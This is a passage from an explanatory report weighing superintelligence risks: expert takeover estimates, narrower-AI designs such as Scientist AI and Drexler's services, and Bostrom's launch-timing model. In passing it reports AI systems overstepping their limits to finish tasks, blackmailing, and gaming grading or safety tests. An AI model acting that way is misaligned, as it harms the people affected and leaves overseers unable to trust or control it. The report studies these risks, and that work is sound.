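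Some experts are much more worried than the reviewers. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, under the name evhub) that he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. These estimates are personal judgements, not experimental results. They don't contradict METR's assessment, because METR studied the models of July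 2026 and the estimates concern later ones.

### Systems far more capable than today's

The 2026 incidents show that a system can cause harm without wanting power or survival. In Anthropic's cases, Claude overstepped its limits while trying to finish its assigned task. A more capable system with the same habit could do much more damage. Claude hid nothing in these cases, so they offer little evidence of a lasting secret goal.

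METR's reassurance holds only while the models remain limited. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI does speed up that research, the limits could disappear sooner than people have planned for.

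None of this shows that people are bound to lose control. Anthropic apparently trained the blackmail out of its newer models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they slowed part of their training after the incidents to improve safety. People can keep learning from failures as long as the failures are small enough to recover from. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people could not recover from even one failure of a system able to defeat everyone.

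A developer can safely test an AI only in situations where going rogue wouldn't succeed, but needs it to behave in situations where going rogue would succeed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that developers first get the AI to follow instructions in the safe situations and make sure that it isn't just pretending. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict it well, and give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour. The plan doesn't require anyone to test a dangerous case directly, but it requires a much better science of how AI systems generalise than exists today.

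Even a system that nearly always behaves well might not be safe enough. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10% even if AI does what people intend in the vast majority of cases. In a reply in the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt says he thinks most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. Rare failures can still happen often if a system makes enough decisions. If a million copies each make 1,000 decisions a day and one decision in a billion goes badly wrong, there will be about one such failure every day. That would be a nuisance if the failure were a false proof, but it could be a catastrophe if the copies command weapons.

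## Could narrower AI deliver the same benefits?

Narrower AI could probably deliver many of the promised benefits, but nobody knows how many, because several of the proposed designs don't fully exist yet. The hardest systems to control would be very capable, able to do almost any task, and able to act on their own. Some researchers want to build systems that lack at least one of these features. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that we would lose surprisingly little by doing so. He points out that better tools could help the millions of talented people the world already has, whereas Amodei imagines millions of digital geniuses. Marcus also expects such tools to be AI's main contribution to fighting disease in the near term.

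### Specialised tools such as AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best-known narrow tool. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids, predicts the position of each atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It doesn't choose a disease to work on or order any chemicals, and a laboratory can check its predictions by measuring the real protein. According to Aguirre, training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 needed.

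Hospitals and laboratories already use many specialised tools, such as the image reader in the Swedish breast-screening trial. But each tool needs its own data, which may not exist, and someone who knows which questions to use it for. Researchers also can't use AlphaFold to find out whether blocking a protein would help a patient.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) suggests covering more tasks by combining many limited systems, an approach he calls "Comprehensive AI Services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Such a system can have broad knowledge without having broad goals. A translation system, for example, may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, returns another and stops.

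Drexler argues that a collection of specialized AI services could eventually do whatever a general superintelligence could, and even improve AI itself, without any single system that rewrites its own code. When people need something new, one service would interpret the request, another would propose designs, and others would test the result and monitor it in use.

Drexler responds to Nate Soares's warning that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He doubts developers would ever treat cancer research as one task. In his proposal, separate systems would model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, while people oversaw spending, animal experiments and treatment, as the law often already requires. Other AI systems could search the plans for harmful effects. He accepts that these systems could still help criminals or help somebody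 build a dangerous agent.

By late 2026 companies had built parts of the system of AI services that Drexler proposed. The search that discovered the ART enzyme system had a similar structure, with separate tasks and reviewers. But the workers and reviewers were all Claude agents, so they may have had the same blind spots. Drexler's argument that services can check one another is stronger if different developers build them in different ways.

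### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to build an AI that understands the world without trying to change it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it "Scientist AI" and expect it to help human scientists, block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and eventually help researchers build superintelligence more safely.

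The core of Scientist AI is a program called the Predictor. It takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, explains in *The Case for Scientist AI* how the system's training would differ from a language model's.

A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, including lies and pleas for survival. LawZero would instead label most text as a record of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company states that its product is safe, the data would record only that the company said so. The Predictor would have to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

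Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction true. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, so it could not improve its score by influencing the outcomes it predicts.

Before releasing an answer, the system would use the Predictor to estimate how much harm the answer might cause. Suppose a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing that estimate would lead to serious harm. The system would then withhold the answer.

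Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, derive an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at any level of fit, among all possible Predictors that fit the training data equally well. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a hidden plan would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such a pattern. But they have not measured either number, and the limit doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or misuse.

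Nobody has built a complete Scientist AI. In late November 2026, LawZero listed design papers and an experiment on existing language models, but its researchers had not yet published a finished method for labelling the data. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that safety-by-design approaches usually differ greatly from how developers train the leading models. It is therefore uncertain whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as those models.

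### Leaving out one of three features

Aguirre would let developers combine any two of autonomy, generality and high intelligence, with safeguards, but not all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. An oracle, which only answers questions, can be general and highly intelligent. He would stop work on systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until people know how to control them.

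To enforce this, Aguirre proposes capping the computation that goes into any model's output, including its training, at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. No developer had reached the first cap when he wrote in March 2025. Anyone who built a system with all three features would also be liable for the harm it did, even if they had not been negligent. Makers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face lighter rules.

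Aguirre's proposed caps on computation would leave ample room for tools like AlphaFold, but computation is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms can do more with the same computation, so governments might have to keep lowering the caps. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. The caps remain a proposal, and the leading companies have moved in the opposite direction by selling general models as agents.

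### Why people might still want general agents

The mathematical proofs of 2026 and the discovery of ART came from general models. A program built only to classify enzymes would probably not have examined a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an enzyme's gene. This is good evidence that specialised tools alone would miss some discoveries. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's services, because the ART agents had one task and a limited run, and people can check a proof without trusting the system that found it.

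Autonomy also saves people a lot of work. The agents finished the ART search in less than a day, over 949 sessions. If a scientist had spent ten minutes approving each session, the approvals would have taken 158 hours, or about four working weeks. Few laboratories would accept that delay for work that seems harmless. They could approve only the risky steps, but somebody would have to recognise those in advance.

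Competition adds to the pressure to hand decisions to AI. Drexler expects machines to take over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, and leaders to keep control of strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. This argument is strong where a few large decisions matter most, but weaker when a company must make thousands of small decisions a day or a leader always accepts the AI's first suggestion.

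Narrow tools can also be dangerous when misused. The software that proposed thousands of possibly toxic molecules was built for drug design, and the models that designed working viruses were specialised in DNA. Making a system narrow reduces the risk of losing control of it but does little to prevent misuse. Aguirre accepts this, and would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system even if it were narrow and passive.

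People can make a pure predictor part of an agent. A short program could use it to estimate how likely each of 1,000 plans is to raise a company's profits, carry out the most likely one, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't rule out such uses. They want any goal-seeking to happen in ordinary code that people can inspect, with the Predictor blocking harmful steps. That would make the goals visible, but somebody who wanted an unrestricted agent could leave out the blocking.

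The Predictor might also acquire a goal during training, such as making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that changing the world would not improve its score on fixed data. A hidden goal could still arise by accident, but it would have to produce many coordinated errors to do serious harm, and errors raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with other, partly independent checks.

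### Example: an Alzheimer's treatment

Suppose a research group wants a drug that slows or prevents Alzheimer's disease. Specialised tools could already do much of the work.

| Step | What specialised tools can do | What needs broad judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Rank genes and proteins linked to the disease | Decide whether a protein causes the disease or only accompanies it |
| Find the target's shape | Predict it, if the protein has a stable one | Very little |
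| Design a molecule | Propose candidates, predict whether they bind and reach the brain | Weigh benefits against likely side effects |
| Test it in cells and animals | Run laboratory robots, analyse images | Judge whether results in mice will hold in people |
| Choose patients | Help read brain scans and blood tests | Decide how early to treat people who still feel well |
| Run the trial | Find eligible patients, check data | Define success, notice unexpected effects |

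Choosing a drug target is probably the hardest step. Two proteins, amyloid and tau, build up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, and researchers have argued for decades about how far each causes the disease. Drugs that clear amyloid slow the decline only modestly. To decide what to try next, somebody has to weigh evidence from genetics, brain scans, animal studies and failed trials. AlphaFold is less useful than usual here, because neither protein has a fixed shape before it starts to clump.

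A system could supply this judgement without being autonomous. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictions are enough to choose good experiments. Suppose a Scientist AI considers two theories of the disease equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is right and 10% of the time if the second is. For another experiment, the figures are 60% and 50%. A positive result would raise the first theory's probability to 90% in the first experiment, but only to about 55% in the second. The group could then run the first experiment itself.

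Keeping people in charge would slow research somewhat. If their meetings and approvals added six months to a 13-year drug project, it would take about 4% longer. If AI had already cut the project to two years, the same six months would make it 25% longer. Leaving people out will therefore become more tempting as the rest of the research gets faster.

### Limiting knowledge and access instead of intelligence

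In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer argues that governments should worry less about how intelligent a system is than about what it knows and can do. Luuk calls the set of actions open to an AI its "control", but "access" is clearer here, because control usually means people's power over the AI. The proposed formula for a system's impact is

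impact = IKC + KC + C

The formula is impact = IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is access, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term covers new discoveries, and the second covers known procedures. The third covers what a system can do with little understanding, such as pressing a button it should not have been able to reach. If I is 1, K is 0.5 and C is 0.2, the impact is 0.4. Halving intelligence reduces it to 0.35, halving knowledge to 0.3 and halving access to 0.2. But the formula assumes that access matters most, because C multiplies every term, so these results are not evidence that it does.

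Luuk also simulated researchers who test ideas one at a time. A very intelligent one picks the best available idea 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while an ordinary one picks the best idea 10% of the time. If a share r of the ideas would work, the intelligent researcher finds a working one faster by a factor of

M = (0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

M is 4.8 when one idea in ten works and 8.3 when one in 100 works, and it can never exceed nine. Each test takes both researchers the same time. In the simulation, even a researcher who always chose correctly needed 902 units of time when the tests were physical and slow, compared with 9.4 when they were digital and fast.

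Compulsory approvals reduced the advantage further, from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in Luuk's digital simulation. For example, if one researcher needs ten days and another 90, a 30-day wait for both cuts the faster one's lead from ninefold to threefold.

The limit of nine depends on the abilities Luuk chose, and it rises to 1,000 when the baseline is a much weaker researcher. Intelligence in this model also means only choosing well from a list. It doesn't include combining old results into a new idea, which matters in mathematics and probably in biology. The simulation supports the narrower point that slow tests and approvals can hold back even a very intelligent system.

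Developers can limit an AI's knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of its training data and restricting what it can look up. The virus-designing models, for example, were trained without data on viruses that infect people. Bostrom doubted that such limits would hold, because a superintelligence might work out a great deal from little evidence. Luuk replies that reasoning often needs to be confirmed by experiment. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. Limits on knowledge also make an AI less useful, since one without knowledge of human viruses won't be much help in developing a vaccine against them.

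Limiting what an AI has access to would often sacrifice fewer benefits than narrowing its abilities. For example, an AI can propose an Alzheimer's drug without being able to order the ingredients. Luuk recommends that systems only give advice by default, that several people approve serious actions, and that some of those actions require a physical step such as turning a key. These measures are weakest where everything happens on computers, as with bank transfers, and Luuk expects companies to resist the delays.

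Luuk disagrees with proposals to cap intelligence, such as Aguirre's, because a cap makes a system less useful and another developer may build an uncapped one. A cap also doesn't address the danger from a less intelligent system that has a dangerous recipe or too much access. But Luuk accepts that if a superintelligence could always get past the barriers, limits on access would fail and only alignment would help. That possibility is harder to dismiss now that OpenAI rates a model as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

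### What evidence would favour one side?

Researchers could compare the approaches by giving the same biological problem to three groups. The first would have specialised tools, the second would have those tools and a general model that only answers questions, and the third would let general agents work alone. Independent laboratories would then test the results. If the second group did about as well as the third, the case for autonomy would be weak. If the agents repeatedly made discoveries like ART that both other groups missed, giving up autonomy would clearly mean losing some benefits.

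LawZero's planned demonstrations should show whether a Predictor can match ordinary models on scientific questions. The Predictor's safety needs a separate test, in which outsiders try to produce one with a hidden goal and see whether the safeguards detect it. Luuk's claims also need trials with real agents, preferably agents that look for ways around the approvals.

Whether people would keep the limits is the hardest thing to test in advance. A hospital might spend years using an AI that only gives advice, then connect it to the ordering system because staff are tired of copying out its suggestions. Records of how often organisations loosen such limits, and why, would show whether narrower AI tends to stay narrow once people depend on it.

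## Do the expected benefits justify the risk of building it?

The expected benefits might justify the risk for people who are alive today and mainly want to live much longer. Anyone who also cares about future generations has reason to accept far less risk. In 2026, Bostrom set out the case from the standpoint of people alive today. It drew strong objections, some from people who had learned to worry about AI from his earlier work.

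### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will probably die within months. If the operation succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. Waiting for a better surgeon may make sense, though the patient could die first.

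Building superintelligence can be compared to a risky medical treatment, with everyone alive as the patient and ageing and disease as the condition. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom responds that everyone will also die if nobody does.

His calculations take a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. The two views differ most about extinction. Both count the deaths of about eight billion people, but only the impersonal view also counts the loss of all later generations, who could be far more numerous.

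### The 97% threshold

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it. If the launch goes well, he assumes that new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

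(1 − x) · 1400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

Even at a 90% risk of death, the average person could expect 140 more years, which is still more than 40.

The threshold is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If a successful launch added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

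Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where readers criticised it at length. One pointed out that the formula treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a certainty of killing 97% of people. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but the 97% chance of extinction is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had not meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that a launch could raise life expectancy at risks up to that level. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally good or bad.

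### When to launch

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer, but some of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model balances the two. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of dying before the launch, m₁ the risk after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls to

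p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This report's own example uses Bostrom's formula and his annual death rates, 1/40 before the launch and 1/1400 after it. If r is 0.2, the risk falls by about 18% a year, and the best time to launch is when it reaches about 11%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait would be nearly eight years.

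In the first year of waiting, the risk of catastrophe falls by nine percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. Once the risk has fallen to 11%, another year would reduce it by only about two points, a benefit roughly offset by that year's deaths. Waiting until then raises the average person's remaining life expectancy from 700 years to about 1,040, even though 17% of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

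The table gives Bostrom's own results for a starting risk of 50%.

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait if all years of life count equally | Best wait if later years count 3% less each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
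| 99% | About 1 year | About 1 year |

The middle column shows that an early launch is better when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk, so people may as well accept it while they are alive to benefit. If progress is very fast, the system becomes fairly safe within a year or two. People should wait longest when progress is between these extremes.

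The right-hand column shows the effect of discounting, or caring less about later years. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life now, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The distant centuries lose most of their value, while dying soon remains almost as bad. The highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%, so people who start at a 50% risk and expect no safety progress should never launch.

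Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatient people want it sooner. Bostrom also allows for the possibility that extra years may matter less to somebody who already has many. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Allowing for this makes the best waits somewhat longer, but in most cases not by much.

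### Move fast, then pause

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after a full system exists, when researchers can study that system and use its help. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, before the easier problems run out. He therefore favours a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, in which developers build AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

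The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. In one version of the model, they test the system repeatedly, launch if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Researchers can use such tests to identify a system with a very high risk, but they can hardly distinguish between these two.

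The burst of safety progress is an assumption. It is plausible because researchers can't test a system until it exists, but a capable system might game the tests. A pause at that stage would also be hard to maintain because rivals would be close behind. Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead.

### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom had left future people out. Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously. His 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. A 2013 paper estimated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

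The timing formula shows how much the choice of view matters. An impersonal version replaces a person's yearly risk of dying with the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity, and it assumes that a successful launch removes that danger. The table again starts from a 50% risk that falls at a rate of 0.2 a year.

| Whose interests count | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
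| An older person with 8 years left | 38% | 1.3 years |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 11% | 7.7 years |
| A young person with 60 years left | 7% | 9.6 years |
| Humanity, if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying it each year | 0.5% | 23 years |
| Humanity, if that chance is 0.01% | 0.05% | 35 years |

People can favor a longer wait before launching superintelligence without being longtermists. One LessWrong reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would do best to wait eight months, and can expect 1,120 more years of life. People willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

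Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct by itself, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He also noted that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. His critic pointed out that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none.

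*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends the opposite view, disputing the claim that the risk of extinction should make people judge AI by different standards from other policies. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader who favours faster development complained that if 10²³ possible future people all count, the billions alive today count for almost nothing. This is a good objection to counting every possible person equally, but it doesn't refute someone who would give up a tenth of a very long life.

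It is unclear how much weight most people give to humanity's survival. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, people who were asked in simple terms did not consider extinction uniquely bad, but more did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future.

### The old and the young

The table also shows a conflict between people alive now. The older person would launch at a 38% risk of killing everyone, including the young person, who would rather wait another eight years. Both could still gain from a launch, so they disagree more about when to launch than about whether to.

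Bostrom thinks fairness favours older people. Many people believe society should give extra weight to those who are worse off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch of superintelligent AI, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. Some philosophers reply that a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life, while a young person who dies in a failed launch has not. Bostrom doubts this. He argues that old age is unattractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which medicine might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

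Grandparents might also prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom thinks young people's wish for their parents and grandparents to live longer roughly cancels this out. That seems doubtful, because many grandparents would refuse to put a grandchild in serious danger to save their own lives, and many grandchildren would not ask them to take that risk.

The averages also don't show who would benefit. If only 3,000 billionaires got the treatments and lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Bostrom's model assumes that everyone benefits.

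### What people value besides a longer life

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected in the LessWrong discussion that besides healthy years, people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and life to remain understandable. Bostrom agreed that these wishes matter but suggested that AI could help with some of them. He said that most people already rely on technology they don't understand, and that AI might explain it better.

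Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a 1,000-year life. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but if he is right, a policy based on Bostrom's figures would impose a gamble that people would refuse.

Some outcomes could also be worse than death. Several readers feared that a small group would control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a launch had a 5% chance of causing 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as a year of good life is good, the highest risk of death worth accepting would fall from 97% to 87%. Each percentage point of this risk lowers the limit by two points, because people would both lose the good life and suffer the bad one.

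### Would the medicine arrive?

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would soon bring rejuvenation, which remains unproven in people. A ten-year delay in the treatments would lower the 97% threshold only to 96%. Doubt about whether they would ever work matters more. Suppose a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing. The threshold would be 77% if all years counted equally, but only about 7% if people discounted later years by 3%. Accepting a very high risk on these grounds therefore requires either great confidence in the medicine or valuing distant centuries almost as much as the next few years.

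People might also get the medicine without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would greatly change the calculation. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years anyway, it might be best to wait 50 years before building it, because most people alive today could expect to survive that long. A LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom models this possibility without estimating how likely it is. That is a serious gap, since narrower AI might produce some of the same treatments. Bostrom replied that AI short of superintelligence might speed up such research, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early.

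### Nobody has agreed to the operation

A surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate, but AI companies have not asked for the public's consent to build superintelligence. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and calls Bostrom's silence on the subject shockingly elitist.

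Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong that analysing the trade-offs can help people decide, whoever should have the final say. That is a fair defence of the calculations. But patients can refuse surgery even if their neighbours want them to have it, whereas nobody could opt out of a failed launch of superintelligence. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but those who voted against it would still be exposed to the risk.

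### Ban it, pause or race?

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Like Bostrom, they want evidence of safety before anyone launches a superintelligence, but they would halt development until that evidence exists, while he would let developers build a nearly complete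 system and then pause.

Bostrom fears that a pause could go wrong in many ways. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, especially if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting. He therefore prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. If the lead were only a few months, the pause would be very short.

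One reader replied that many of these describe a failed pause. The reader argued that a successful one would also cover algorithms, and that governments would not lift it until there was agreement that it was safe to continue. The reader also thought that controlling large data centres would currently be no harder than controlling nuclear material. That may be true, but better algorithms would weaken such controls, as they would Aguirre's caps on computation.

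Others argue mainly against racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races might lose, provoke a war or help create a system that nobody controls. They don't think China is committed to a race yet, so they want the United States to avoid provoking one and to work on safety both alone and with other countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports their discussion from November. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

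### Public opinion

Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

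These figures show little of the public consent that Häggström wants, but they don't show majority support for a ban either. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want it to cure cancer. A person who is "somewhat concerned" might put the risk of extinction at 1% or 30%, and the difference is crucial in Bostrom's model. The polls also cover only one country, while a failed launch could kill people everywhere.
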